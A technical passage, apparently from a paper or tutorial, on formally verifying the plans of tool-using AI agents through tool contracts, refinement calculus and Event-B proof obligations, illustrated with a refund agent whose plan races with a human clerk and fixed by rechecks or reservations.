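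Single commands are easier to handle, as Lamprou and colleagues' results show, but even these are awkward. Plain `rm` fails on a directory, `rm -r` deletes the directory and everything in it, and `rm -f` ignores missing files. Each combination of options needs its own contract, and the outcome still depends on what is at the path when the command runs. Achalla and Kumar (2025) observe in *NaSh* that people cope by running a command, inspecting the result and reverting if necessary, but this doesn't help with a proof that must be completed before the first action. Agents also rarely send one command at a time. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Bash All You Need?* that when agents had only a shell, over 94% of their shell calls combined commands or used other shell constructs, and that on one of the two benchmarks 68% contained control flow such as loops.

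Replacing the shell with a narrow wrapper restores a usable contract. If the refund agent needs to store a customer's photograph, the developer can give it save_photo(*o*), which accepts an order number, checks that it consists only of digits, and builds the command itself. Its frame condition is a single file. If the wrapper accepted any text as a file name, that text could contain a second command, and the contract would be worthless. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks constraints by how firmly they hold, from an instruction in the prompt, to a check in code, to a constraint that the model cannot violate because it never receives the capability. Removing the shell gives a constraint of this strongest kind. If the agent must keep the shell, a sandbox that confines it to one directory and blocks the network at least provides a coarse frame condition.

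A certificate requires a fixed list of wrapped tools, but agents perform worse with such a list than with a shell alone. In tests by Mak and colleagues, they scored 22 to 25 percentage points lower on a simulated software company's tasks and 5 to 7 points lower on tasks from banking, consulting and law. The larger gap may partly reflect the 60 tools that the researchers wrote for the test, since the benchmark came with none. They recommend the shell where the operator can isolate it, and a fixed list where security rules require one.

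A proof about the listed tools also does not cover channels that the model of the system leaves out, and the agent incidents of 2026 show that such channels matter in practice.

### Forms a plan can take

The form of the plan determines what can be proved about it. If an agent picks each tool call only after seeing the last result, there is no plan to prove anything about.

| Form | What it can express | What software can check |
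|---|---|---|
| Prose | Anything, often ambiguously | Nothing until someone translates it |
| Flat action list | One fixed sequence of calls | Each precondition in turn, if the contracts determine the results |
| Branching state machine | Choices that depend on results, and repetition within a finite set of states | Every reachable state, by model checking |
| Hierarchical task network | Tasks, and alternative ways to split them into subtasks | Whether a finished sequence follows the permitted splits |
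| Program with loops | Choices, data of any size, and any number of repetitions | Proof obligations, once each loop has an invariant |
| Event-B machine | Events in any order that their guards allow, including other people's actions | Proof obligations for invariants and for refinement |

A state machine can represent the "if" in the airline plan, which a flat list can't, and it can be checked quickly. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that extracts a graph from an agent's workflow and checks it in under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. It found that 55% of 18 workflows broke a rule requiring a person's approval. However, the graph has to exist before the agent starts work, and an agent that plans for each request produces a new one every time. According to the survey, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions.

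A hierarchical task network looks most like refinement, since it splits a task such as "settle the complaint" into subtasks such as "check the damage" and "pay". But whoever writes the network only claims that the subtasks achieve the task. Proving it requires a precondition and a postcondition for each task, as in Mermet and colleagues' trees.

Event-B has proof obligations for refinement and can model the staff who add approvals while the agent works. It has no built-in way to order steps, so a plan with a fixed order needs an extra variable that records the current step. Programs express order more naturally, and language models are trained on far more of them. Soteria has its own plan language. Mak and colleagues tested a related approach, in which the model writes a restricted Python program that can act only through the listed tools. With Opus 4.8, this approach scored 53% on the software-company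 tasks, compared with 45% for calling the same tools one by one and 69% for using the shell. With GPT-5.5, it did no better than single calls.

### Loops

A branch adds a case to a proof. A loop may run any number of times, so the checker can't go through the cases one by one. Suppose a batch of lamps arrived cracked, each cost at most 50, and *todo* is the set of affected orders, all locked and none yet refunded:

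```
while todo is not empty
    choose o from todo
    send_refund(o, paid(o))
    remove o from todo
```

The policy's invariant, refunded(*o*) ≤ paid(*o*), is too weak to prove this loop safe. It allows an order on which the shop has already refunded 10, and a full refund would then exceed the price. The loop needs the stronger invariant that every order in *todo* has a refunded total of 0. This holds at the start. Each pass changes the refunded total of one order and removes that order from the set, while the frame condition and the locks keep the other totals at 0. So the invariant holds before every pass, however many passes the loop makes.

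The proof works even if a payment times out, because the order leaves *todo* regardless. If the plan put timed-out orders back in *todo* to retry the payment, the invariant would fail, since the first payment might have gone through.

We also need to show that the loop ends. It does, because the number of orders in *todo* falls by one on each pass and can't drop below zero. A loop that retries a payment until it succeeds has no such quantity, unless the plan also limits the number of attempts. A safety property doesn't require termination, because a plan can run forever without overpaying anyone. But a Hoare triple's guarantee about the final state applies only if the plan ends.

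No algorithm can find a suitable invariant, or decide termination, for every program. The language model that writes a loop should therefore also supply an invariant and a termination argument, which the checker can test. Alternatively, the plan language can cap every loop at, say, 20 passes, and the checker can write out each pass, though this makes the proof obligations larger.

### Model checking a plan written in prose

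*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the plan in prose and has a language model translate it for a model checker. It uses PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems, and simplifies the benchmark's verification task to deciding whether a plan is valid. The language model receives one worked example and a description of the problem, and must write two inputs for the model checker.

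The first was a Kripke structure, which is a graph of states with arrows for the possible transitions and a list of the facts true in each state. Every fact became a yes-or-no variable, every action became a transition with its precondition as a guard, and an extra variable kept the actions in order. The second was a temporal-logic formula, F(goal), meaning that the goal eventually holds. The model checker NuSMV then checked whether the structure satisfied the formula. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly.

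| Method | No usable translation | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95% |

F1 combines the share of accepted plans that were valid with the share of valid plans that the method accepted. Both scores leave out the cases with no usable translation. If those count as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV gave the right verdict on about 89% of the plans. GPT-5 alone was right more often and took a third of the time.

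Ramani and colleagues argue that the formal route is still worthwhile because a direct judgement carries no guarantee. But NuSMV guarantees only that GPT-5's structure satisfies GPT-5's formula, and neither of these is the plan itself. If the plan has the agent pay without asking for a photograph, but GPT-5's translation adds that request, NuSMV will verify a structure that includes a check the agent never makes. Ramani and colleagues found some models that passed without fully reflecting the plan's intent. The F1 score doesn't measure how many, because it compares verdicts with the correct answers, and a wrong structure can still lead to the right verdict. The formula F(goal) is also a liveness property, so a plan can satisfy it and still break a safety rule on the way to the goal.

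The remedy is to check the same object that the executor runs. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin have a language model write a farm robot's mission as a behaviour tree, a structured file of actions and conditions. A fixed converter turns that file into input for the model checker SPIN, and the robot executes the same file. If the converter is correct, the proof applies to the mission the robot runs. The formula that SPIN checks is still a language model's interpretation of the farmer's request, and a model from another company approves it by looking at sample runs. The paper's fragment of temporal logic also leaves out "always", so a rule such as "never enter the ditch" has to become "stay out of the ditch until the mission is finished".

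## Refining the specification into a plan and proving each step

In the refund agent's specification, only the Refund event pays out money. The agent's tools have contracts, and refinement must produce a plan that connects the specification to these tools. Llano, Ireland and Grov, in *Refinement Plans for Reasoned Modelling*, distinguish two approaches to refinement. In the rule-based approach, developers may take only the steps that a fixed set of rules permits. In posit-and-prove, they write the next version however they like and then prove that it refines the previous one. The refinement calculus is rule-based, while Event-B uses posit-and-prove. Event-B can also model other people's actions, and whether the proof of the refund plan finds a serious error depends on modelling them.

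### The rules of the refinement calculus

Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, write an unfinished part of a program as a specification statement:

w : [P, Q]

This stands for any piece of program that starts where P holds, changes only the variables w (called the frame), and stops where Q holds. The developer replaces such statements one at a time until only tool calls and control flow remain. In the table, ⊑ means "is refined by".

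| Rule | Refinement | What the developer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the precondition | w:[P, Q] ⊑ w:[P′, Q] | P ⇒ P′ |
| Strengthen the postcondition | w:[P, Q] ⊑ w:[P, Q′] | Q′ ⇒ Q, given that P held at the start |
| Split the goal | w:[P, Q] ⊑ w:[P, M] ; w:[M, Q] | Nothing, but Q must not mention starting values |
| Branch | w:[P, Q] ⊑ if G₁ then w:[P ∧ G₁, Q], if G₂ then w:[P ∧ G₂, Q] | P ⇒ G₁ ∨ G₂ |
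| Loop | w:[P, Q] ⊑ while G repeat w:[Inv ∧ G ∧ V = k, Inv ∧ 0 ≤ V < k] | P ⇒ Inv, and Inv ∧ ¬G ⇒ Q; Q must not mention starting values |
| Call a tool with contract f:[Pₜ, Qₜ] | w:[P, Q] ⊑ the call | P ⇒ Pₜ; P at the start and Qₜ at the end imply Q; f lies within w |

Morgan and colleagues proved their laws from Dijkstra's theory of programs, so a developer has to prove only what is in the last column. Meyer and Weber have since built a theory of programs and specifications from set theory alone in *Meanings as programs* (2025). It defines refinement using the ordinary subset relation, and they checked its theorems by machine.

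It is easy to weaken or strengthen the wrong condition. A subgoal that must work for orders under 100 can be replaced by one that works for all orders, since that covers more cases, but not by one that works only while the payment service is online. Similarly, "refund at most 80" can be replaced by "refund exactly 50" but not by "refund at most 100".

Splitting a goal requires no proof, but the University of Southampton's *Refinement Laws* allows it only if the final condition does not mention starting values. For example, if the goal is "refunded = old refunded + 80", the second half keeps this condition after the split, but "old" now means the total at the midpoint. If the first half refunds 30, the whole plan refunds 110. The remedy is to name the starting total, say R, and write the goal as "refunded = R + 80". R is used only in the proof and does not appear in the finished plan.

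The branches have to cover every case that P allows. If a tool for assessing damage can answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", a plan with branches only for "yes" and "no" fails this test.

In the loop rule, V is the variant, a whole number that falls on every pass. For example, an order look-up sometimes fails, so the plan may try it up to five times. The invariant is that the variable *record* is either empty or correct, and the variant is the number of tries left. The loop runs while *record* is empty and tries remain. When it stops, either *record* is correct or the tries have run out, so the goal Q must allow for an empty *record*. A developer who forgot this case would find that Inv ∧ ¬G ⇒ Q is false.

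The rule for tools combines the rules on preconditions and postconditions with a check on the frame. Morgan and colleagues give the example of a procedure, Find(v, i), that sets *i* to a position in an array where the value *v* occurs. The public definition of Find contains only a specification statement, and a programmer who needs that statement can write the call without seeing the code. An agent's developer can likewise use another company's payment service by relying on its specification, without seeing its code.

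A bad choice of step can leave a subgoal that no program could achieve. Morgan and colleagues call it a miracle and give a test for it: w:[P, Q] is feasible exactly when P guarantees that some values of w satisfy Q. Suppose a planner works backwards from a payment, finds that the goods must be damaged beforehand, and creates the subgoal

reply : [true, o ∈ damaged]

This statement may change only the reply to the customer, and no reply can break an intact lamp. The test therefore rejects the subgoal immediately, whereas a planner without the test might keep looking for a suitable tool.

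The rules can lead from the same specification to different plans. In an example from University of Cambridge lecture slides, a specification of sorting leads to either bubble sort or insertion sort, depending on which laws the developer applies.

### Deriving the refund plan by rule

A customer paid 120 for an order that arrived damaged. The shop has already refunded 40, and the customer asks for another 80, which a person has approved. Let *a* be the amount requested and R the total refunded at the start. Leaving approval and damage aside for now, the goal is

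refunded : [refunded = R ∧ R ≤ paid, refunded = R ∨ (refunded = R + a ∧ R + a ≤ paid)]

The agent must therefore pay exactly *a* without exceeding the limit, or pay nothing. Four steps produce a plan:

1. Add two local variables, *p* and *r*, and split the goal at the midpoint M, which is p = paid ∧ r = refunded ∧ refunded = R ∧ R ≤ paid. The order look-up fills the first half, because it copies both figures and changes nothing else.
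2. Branch on whether r + a ≤ p. The two branches cover every case.
3. In the paying branch, call send_refund. It requires refunded + a ≤ paid, which follows from M and r + a ≤ p. Afterwards, refunded = R + a, as the goal requires.
4. In the other branch, do nothing. M already includes refunded = R.

The result is short:

```
p, r := look_up(o)
if r + a ≤ p then send_refund(o, a)
else refuse
```

Every step is valid for an agent that works alone. With p = 120 and r = 40, the test passes because 40 + 80 = 120, and the total ends at 120. But if a clerk refunds 60 by hand between the look-up and the payment, the test still passes because it uses the cached 40, and the agent pays 80. The shop has then refunded 180 on an order that cost 120.

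The derivation assumed that M would still hold when the agent paid, because it held when the look-up ended. The full contract for send_refund ruled out this race by requiring a lock on the order. If the payment service offers no lock, the proof also has to account for the clerk's actions.

### What Event-B requires

An Event-B machine describes the agent's plan and the actions of everyone else who can change the state. Abrial and colleagues define events as atomic, meaning that each one happens completely or not at all, and no two overlap. When the guards of several events are true, any of those events may come next, so a clerk can act between any two of the agent's steps.

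The specification's variables are *v* and the plan's are *w*, and a prime marks their values after an event. I(v) is the specification's invariant, and J(v, w) is the gluing invariant. G is the guard of the event in the specification, and H is the guard of the event in the plan. The table simplifies the formulas. *Reference Card* (Abrial and Hoang, 2008) gives them in full.

| Obligation | Formula | Plain reading |
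|---|---|---|
| Invariant preservation (INV) | given I(v), G(v) and the change from v to v′, show I(v′) | If the invariant holds before the event, it holds afterwards. |
| Guard strengthening (GRD) | given I(v), J(v, w) and H(w), show G(v) | Whenever the plan can take this step, the specification allows the matching event. |
| Simulation (SIM, with INV for J) | given I(v), J(v, w), H(w) and the change from w to w′, show that the specification allows a change from v to some v′ with J(v′, w′) | The specification can match the step, and the two states still correspond afterwards. |
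| Feasibility (FIS) | given I(v) and G(v), show that some v′ satisfies the action | An event that can start has at least one possible result. |
| Well-definedness (WD) | for an expression f(x), show that f is a partial function and x ∈ dom(f) | The expression has a value. |
| Variant for new events (NAT, VAR) | given I(v), J(v, w), H(w) and the change from w to w′, show V(w) ∈ ℕ and V(w′) < V(w) | New steps cannot go on forever without one of the other events happening. |

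Invariants also have to hold in the initial state, which needs its own proof.

The gluing invariant is most important in data refinement, where the plan stores information differently from the specification. The specification keeps one number per order, refunded(*o*). A payment service may keep a ledger instead, which lists each payment separately. The gluing invariant is then refunded = sum(ledger). When the agent pays *a*, the specification adds *a* to its number and the service appends *a* to its list, which gives this obligation:

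given refunded = sum(ledger), show refunded + a = sum(ledger with a appended)

This is true. If the service records refunds as negative amounts, the sum falls by *a* and the proof fails, which reveals the wrong sign.

When the specification leaves a choice open, the developer helps the simulation proof by naming the choice that matches the plan's step, which is called a witness. In the river puzzle of Ammar and Bhiri, an abstract crossing carries *c* cannibals and *m* missionaries. For the concrete event in which one cannibal crosses alone, the witness is c = 1 and m = 0. For the agent's payment, the witness is the order and the amount in the customer's request. Abrial and colleagues put witnesses in the model so that nobody has to search for them during the proof.

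Feasibility and well-definedness catch more ordinary mistakes. Suppose an action chooses a goodwill refund of at least 1 from the amount still available. On a fully refunded order no such number exists, so the event needs the guard refunded < paid. An expression such as paid(*o*) has no value if the customer has mistyped the order number. Hoang's *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method* explains that Event-B reads conditions from left to right. The test that the order exists must therefore come before the test that the refund is within its price, or the condition is not well-defined.

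A plan also contains steps that are not in the specification, such as looking up an order. Each of these new events must refine "do nothing", so it may not change the state that the specification describes. It must also lower the variant. For a plan with the steps *read*, *pay* and *done*, the variant can be the number of steps left, which is 2, 1 or 0. The look-up lowers it from 2 to 1. Proving this requires the guard step = read, because the same action in the state *done* would raise the variant from 0 to 1. Abrial and Hoang's reference card lists the guard among the hypotheses, but the formula in Abrial and colleagues' paper on Rodin omits it, so anyone writing an obligation generator should follow the card.

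### The proof fails at the clerk

Here is the derived plan as an Event-B machine, for one order *o* and one requested amount a > 0. The variables *paid* and *refunded* refer to that order.

```
Read                            (new)
  when  step = read
  then  p := paid
        r := refunded
        step := pay

Pay                             (refines Refund)
  when  step = pay
        r + a ≤ p
        a > 50 ⇒ (o, a) ∈ approved
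        o ∈ damaged
  then  refunded := refunded + a
        approved := approved \ {(o, a)}
        step := done

Clerk(b)                        (refines Refund)
  when  b > 0
        refunded + b ≤ paid
        b > 50 ⇒ (o, b) ∈ approved
        o ∈ damaged
  then  refunded := refunded + b
        approved := approved \ {(o, b)}
```

Another new event, Refuse, moves from *pay* to *done* when r + a > p. The Approve event is unchanged from the specification.

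Most obligations are immediate. The clerk's guards are those of the specification, and Pay repeats the conditions on approval and damage word for word. Its limit is different, because it uses cached figures:

Pay, limit, GRD: given refunded ≤ paid and r + a ≤ p, show refunded + a ≤ paid

No proof exists, because the hypotheses don't relate *r* to *refunded*. A solver can return the counterexample paid = p = 120, r = 40, refunded = 100 and a = 80. The counterexample alone doesn't show that the plan is wrong, because the machine might never reach such a state.

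Abrial and colleagues met the same kind of failure in their model of people entering and leaving a building. They replaced the sets *in* and *out* with a status for each person, and Rodin could not prove that somebody with the status OUT belonged to the set *out*. They turned the failed formula into a gluing invariant, "every registered person with the status OUT is in *out*", and the obligation went through. The corresponding invariant for the refund plan is

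J: step = pay ⇒ p = paid ∧ r = refunded

With J, the limit follows, because refunded + a = r + a ≤ p = paid. But J must survive every event. Read establishes it. Pay and Refuse leave the step *pay*, after which J requires nothing, and Approve changes none of its variables. That leaves the clerk:

Clerk, J, INV: given step = pay, r = refunded and b > 0, show r = refunded + b

This is false for every *b*. The obligation's label contains the event that breaks the invariant, and the hypothesis step = pay shows that this happens between the look-up and the payment. Filling in the figures from the example turns the failure into a trace that anyone at the shop can read.

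| Event | paid | refunded | r (cached) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 40 | none |
| Read | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Clerk refunds 60 | 120 | 100 | 40 |
| Agent refunds 80 | 120 | 180 | 40 |

The row before the agent's payment is the solver's counterexample, so the machine can reach it after all.

### Why the cached total must be an upper bound

J requires the cached total to be exact, which is more than the payment needs. Since *paid* never changes, p = paid holds from the look-up onwards. The limit then follows from a weaker condition, refunded ≤ r:

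refunded + a ≤ r + a ≤ paid

No weaker condition would be enough. If the true total exceeded *r* by just 1, a customer could request *a* = *paid* − *r*, the full amount that appears to be left. The cached test would pass, and the shop would pay 1 too much.

The cached figure *r* can therefore be too high, but it must never be too low. If it is too high, the agent refuses a refund it could have paid, which annoys a customer but breaks no rule. However, refund totals only rise, so an old reading may be too low. If clerks could only reverse refunds and never make them, an old reading would be safe.

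Weakening J to refunded ≤ *r* doesn't fix this plan, because the clerk's refund breaks that condition too. Either the payment must stop relying on *r*, or something must prevent the clerk from raising the total above *r*.

### Rechecking at the moment of payment

Suppose the shop gets a refund tool that compares the true total with the limit and pays in one indivisible action. The cached test in Pay then gives way to a test of the real figures:

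```
Pay                             (refines Refund)
  when  step = pay
        refunded + a ≤ paid
        a > 50 ⇒ (o, a) ∈ approved
        o ∈ damaged
  then  refunded := refunded + a
        approved := approved \ {(o, a)}
        step := done
```

Guard strengthening is now trivial to prove, because the goal refunded + a ≤ paid is one of the hypotheses. The same hypothesis implies that the total stays within the limit after the payment. The clerk's event is unchanged, but it no longer has to preserve J, because the proof doesn't use J. A new event, Decline, moves to *done* if the tool finds too little money left or no approval. Decline changes only *step*, so it refines "do nothing", and it lowers the variant from 1 to 0.

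In the example, the tool rejects the call because 100 + 80 exceeds 120, so the total stays at 100. The agent can still look up the order first to avoid a pointless call, but safety no longer depends on what it read.

This proof is short because the tool contract now covers the hard part. Event-B treats every event as atomic, so writing the test and the payment as one event assumes that the real tool performs them atomically. If the provider implements the "recheck" as a look-up followed by a payment, the race returns inside the service. Modelling those two actions as separate events would make the clerk's obligation fail again.

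The approval needs the same protection. A clerk who refunds 80 on the order uses up the approval for 80 that the agent has seen. The payment service doesn't track approvals, so the shop needs a gateway that handles each order's refunds one at a time, checks the approval, and marks it as used. Clerks and agents must both use it. Damage is simpler because no event in the specification changes the set *damaged*. A correct finding of damage therefore stays correct, but the proof doesn't establish that the finding was correct to begin with.

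If Decline sent the plan back to the look-up, the variant would rise from 1 to 2 and the obligation for new events would fail. If the number of tries is limited, the variant can be 2 × (tries left) + (steps left). Each retry then lowers the variant by 1, because using up a try subtracts 2 and the extra step adds 1.

### Reserving the money before payment

A reservation lets the payment happen later than the check. The service keeps an amount *held* for the order, initially 0, and clerks may not spend held money. The plan now has the steps *reserve*, *pay* and *done*.

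```
Reserve                         (new)
  when  step = reserve
        refunded + a ≤ paid
        a > 50 ⇒ (o, a) ∈ approved
  then  held := a
        step := pay

Pay                             (refines Refund)
  when  step = pay
        o ∈ damaged
  then  refunded := refunded + a
        approved := approved \ {(o, a)}
        held := 0
        step := done

Clerk(b)                        (refines Refund)
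  when  b > 0
        refunded + held + b ≤ paid
        b > 50 ⇒ (o, b) ∈ approved ∧ b ≠ held
        o ∈ damaged
  then  refunded := refunded + b
        approved := approved \ {(o, b)}
```

The condition b ≠ held stops a clerk from using the approval that the agent has set aside. If the reservation is impossible, a Refuse event moves straight to *done*. The proof uses three invariants:

- J₁: refunded + held ≤ paid
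- J₂: step = pay ⇒ held = a
- J₃: held > 50 ⇒ (o, held) ∈ approved

All three hold at the start, when *held* is 0 and the plan has not reached *pay*. The obligations that need an argument are these:

| Event and condition | Given | Show | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve, J₁ | refunded + a ≤ paid | refunded + a ≤ paid | The goal is the guard. |
| Pay, limit | refunded + held ≤ paid, held = a | refunded + a ≤ paid | Put a in place of held. |
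| Pay, approval | J₃, held = a | a > 50 ⇒ (o, a) ∈ approved | Put a in place of held. |
| Pay, J₁ | refunded + held ≤ paid, held = a | (refunded + a) + 0 ≤ paid | The hold becomes a refund of the same size. |
| Clerk, limit | refunded + held + b ≤ paid, held ≥ 0 | refunded + b ≤ paid | Leaving out held cannot raise the sum. |
| Clerk, J₁ | refunded + held + b ≤ paid | (refunded + b) + held ≤ paid | The two sums are equal. |
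| Clerk, J₃ | held > 50, (o, held) ∈ approved, b > 50 ⇒ b ≠ held | (o, held) ∈ approved \ {(o, b)} | If b equalled held, it would be above 50, which the guard forbids. |

J₂ needs little work, since Reserve sets *held* to *a* and the clerk changes neither *held* nor *step*.

In the example, the agent reserves the remaining 80. The clerk's refund of 60 would then bring the total to 40 + 80 + 60 = 180, which exceeds 120, so the clerk's software rejects it. If the clerk acts first, the total is 100 and the agent's reservation fails. In either case, the shop never refunds more than 120.

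The reservation also provides the upper bound that the cached figure lacked. Until the agent pays, J₁ and J₂ together guarantee refunded ≤ paid − a, which is 40 here. If only 10 had been refunded so far, a clerk could still refund another 30 while the agent has 80 reserved. The agent's reading of 10 would then be out of date, but its payment would still be safe.

Real reservations often expire, so that a crashed agent doesn't block an order for good. Adding an event Expire, which sets *held* to 0 at any time, produces a new failure:

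Expire, J₂, INV: given step = pay and held = a, show 0 = a

This is false because *a* is positive. In the corresponding trace, the hold expires, a clerk spends the money, and the agent pays anyway. To fix this, the developer adds held = a to the guard of Pay and drops J₂. But the payment service then has to test the hold and pay in one indivisible action, so an expiring reservation requires the same kind of tool as the recheck.

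The reservation also changes the clerk's event, which is valid in Event-B because a refinement may strengthen a guard. The notation doesn't show that the agent's developer can't control the clerk. The developer could "prove" the original plan in the same way, by adding step ≠ pay to the clerk's guard. J would then hold because clerks in the model would wait whenever the agent was between its look-up and its payment, but real clerks in a shop with no lock would not. Anyone reviewing such a proof should therefore find the software that enforces each guard on other people's actions. For the reservation, every screen where staff can make a refund must take holds into account.

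### Reading a failed obligation

A failed obligation can mean that the specification is false, the plan is wrong, an invariant is missing, or the prover could not prove a true formula. The obligation's label helps narrow down the cause before anyone reads the formula. According to the Event-B wiki's *Proof Obligation Names*, the label contains the event, the invariant, guard or action concerned, and a code for the kind of obligation. A GRD failure means the plan can take a step that the prover cannot show the specification permits. An INV failure points to an event that may break an invariant, and that event may be somebody else's.

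The next step is to check whether the formula is true. If a solver finds values that satisfy the hypotheses but violate the goal, the formula is false. If it finds none, the prover may simply have run out of time. According to training material from the IMDEA Software Institute (2022), the set of proved obligations can vary with the prover version and even the processor speed, because of timeouts. A plan may therefore pass on a developer's computer and fail on a busy server. A longer time limit, another prover or an intermediate lemma may help. Llano and colleagues recommend adding a refinement layer between two models that are too far apart, so that each proof is smaller.

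If the formula is false, the counterexample may describe a state that the machine never reaches, because an obligation covers every state that satisfies the invariants, and weak invariants allow many unreachable states. In an example from the IMDEA material, a program scans a list from left to right for a value that is known to be there. The step "move one place to the right" fails its simulation obligation because the prover can't show that the next position is still inside the list. The program is correct, but the model lacks an invariant. Morgan and colleagues derive a similar search using the invariant that the value occurs at the current position or later. If the value isn't at the current position, it must be further on, so there is a next position to move to.

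The developer can check whether the counterexample is reachable by running a model checker such as ProB, which searches for a trace to it from the start. If it finds one, the failure is real. If it finds none within its limits, the developer tries to prove, as an invariant, the fact that seems to rule the state out. If that proof also fails, the new failure is often more informative. In the refund plan, the first failed obligation concerned Pay, where nothing was obviously wrong. Adding J as an invariant moved the failure to the clerk and exposed the race.

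Once there is a real trace, someone has to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable. The shop's owner will reject refunds totalling 180 on an order of 120, so the plan is wrong. But suppose the customer paid 120 for the goods and 10 for delivery, and the plan refunds 130. If *paid* covers only the goods, the same obligation fails and the trace looks much the same. This time the owner may say that customers with damaged goods also get the delivery charge back, in which case the specification needs to change.

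Sometimes a failed proof reveals a question that nobody had considered. Abrial and colleagues added to their building model the invariant that every registered person is either inside or outside. The event for registering a new person broke this invariant because it put the newcomer in neither set. They decided that new people start outside and changed the event accordingly.

The quickest way to get rid of a failed GRD obligation is to copy its goal into the plan's guard. For Pay, this means adding refunded + a ≤ paid, which is the same change to the model that the indivisible recheck makes. With the recheck, however, the shop has a tool that tests the condition when it pays, while copying the goal changes only the model. REMO, a prototype by Llano and colleagues, uses failed proofs to suggest stronger guards and missing invariants, and leaves the user to decide whether to apply them. Before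 accepting a stronger guard, the user should be able to name the tool call that tests it.

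## What refinement preserves and what it does not

Each proof obligation in the refund plan concerns a single event, but the shop wants a guarantee about whole executions, namely that refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. Refinement carries that kind of guarantee from the specification down to the plan. It doesn't guarantee that the plan gets anything done, that it keeps information confidential, or that the available tools can carry out an abstract plan.

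### Why a safety proof carries over

One can treat a property of traces as the set of traces that have it. Let P be the set of traces in which no refund total exceeds the amount paid. A description M satisfies P if tr(M) ⊆ P. If M₂ refines M₁ and both use the same variables, then

tr(M₂) ⊆ tr(M₁) ⊆ P

so M₂ satisfies P too. Mantel (2001), in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, rests the argument on nothing more than the transitivity of the subset relation. A further refinement M₃ adds another link on the left, and so does every later step. The developer therefore has to prove P only once, for the specification.

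When a plan uses different variables from the abstract model, *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses a function α to translate concrete traces into abstract ones, so that refinement means α(tr(M₂)) ⊆ tr(M₁). The plan then inherits a translated version of the property. For example, if the payment service keeps a ledger, refunded ≤ paid becomes sum(ledger) ≤ paid.

The translations compose over several steps, so a gap in any of them weakens the final guarantee. Suppose a late step adds a second ledger for store credit, and the translation ignores it. Every inclusion still holds, but a customer could receive 120 in cash and 50 in credit on an order that cost 120. A reviewer should write out the original property in the variables of the finished plan and check that it still means what the shop wanted.

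### When a refinement mapping exists

Event-B proves inclusion one step at a time, and it's natural to ask whether this can always succeed when a plan really does refine its specification. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, studied the question for a function *f* from the plan's states to the specification's states. In their setting, a state has a visible part and an internal part. A specification consists of a state machine and a supplementary condition, which usually says what must eventually happen. The function is a refinement mapping if:

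1. *f* leaves the visible part of every state unchanged.
2. *f* takes initial states to initial states.
3. Whenever the plan can step from *s* to *t*, either the specification can step from *f(s)* to *f(t)*, or *f(s)* = *f(t)*.
4. *f* takes every behaviour of the plan to one that satisfies the specification's supplementary condition.

The first three conditions concern single states or pairs of states, so a prover can check them without reasoning about whole traces. If a refinement mapping exists, the specification allows everything the plan visibly does. However, a correct plan may have no refinement mapping, and Abadi and Lamport give three possible reasons.

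The specification may include past events that the plan doesn't store. For example, one version of the refund specification keeps a log of every refund. If the plan stores only the total refunded, a total of 60 could come from one refund of 60 or two of 30, so no function of the plan's state produces the log. The developer can add a history variable to the plan to record past events without affecting the plan's behavior.

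The specification may also fix a choice earlier than the plan does. Suppose it records in a hidden variable, as soon as a request arrives, whether the customer will get the money. If the plan makes that choice only after looking up the order, its state before the look-up is the same either way, so *f* cannot determine the variable's value from that state. A prophecy variable supplies the value by predicting the plan's later choice. It must allow a correct prediction for every possible future, or it would remove some of the plan's behaviours.

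Finally, the specification may take more steps than the implementation. Abadi and Lamport describe two clocks that display hours and minutes and count seconds internally, one by single seconds and the other by tens. They look identical from outside. But if the first clock is the specification, the second clock's five hidden steps between visible changes are too few to match the first clock's 59. Adding steps to the second clock that change only an auxiliary variable fixes this.

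Abadi and Lamport's completeness theorem says that these additions are always enough under three hypotheses. If S₁ implements S₂, one can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to S₁ and find a refinement mapping to S₂, provided that:

- S₁ is machine closed, which means that its supplementary condition rules out no finite run that its state machine allows. A plan that can accept a request about an intact lamp, but whose supplementary condition says that every request ends in a refund, fails this test if the policy forbids that refund.
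- S₂ has finite invisible nondeterminism. After any finite number of visible steps, there are only finitely many possibilities for the hidden part. A specification that begins by secretly picking any whole number of retries fails this test.
- S₂ is internally continuous. If it forbids a complete behaviour, one can tell from the visible part and some finite portion of the whole.

Every safety specification is internally continuous, and every safety property has a specification with finite invisible nondeterminism. Refinement mappings can therefore always prove safety if the specifications are suitably written. Abadi and Lamport did not know whether a similar result held for arbitrary liveness properties.

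The theorem doesn't make the variables easy to find. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, admit that they never managed to define the original kind of prophecy variable for a realistic example. They propose a simpler kind that predicts which of several actions will come next. According to *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017), a proof needs a history variable when the specification keeps information about past events longer than necessary, and a prophecy variable when it fixes a choice earlier than necessary. Someone writing a specification for agents can avoid much of this work by leaving each choice open until an action depends on it.

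### A plan that does nothing

An empty plan makes no tool calls, so it breaks no safety rule and refines any specification made only of safety rules. Lamport and Merz make the same point with a clock that displays the hour. Their basic formula also allows the clock to stop forever, so they add a separate liveness condition that it never halts while it could still take a step. They consider it a feature that the basic formula allows halting, because safety and liveness need different methods of proof.

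If traces are complete executions and the specification requires progress, the subset argument shows that refinement preserves that requirement too. But the refund specification defines only what may happen, and refinement may strengthen any guard, even to "false". Progress therefore requires separate proof obligations.

The reservation plan for refunds shows why. Its Reserve event checks the limit and the approval, and its Pay event checks for damage. If the goods are intact, the agent reserves 80 and can then neither pay nor refuse. The shop never overpays, but the plan is stuck with 80 on hold. The obligation that exposes the fault is freedom from deadlock:

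given the invariants and step ≠ done, show that the guard of Reserve, Refuse or Pay is true

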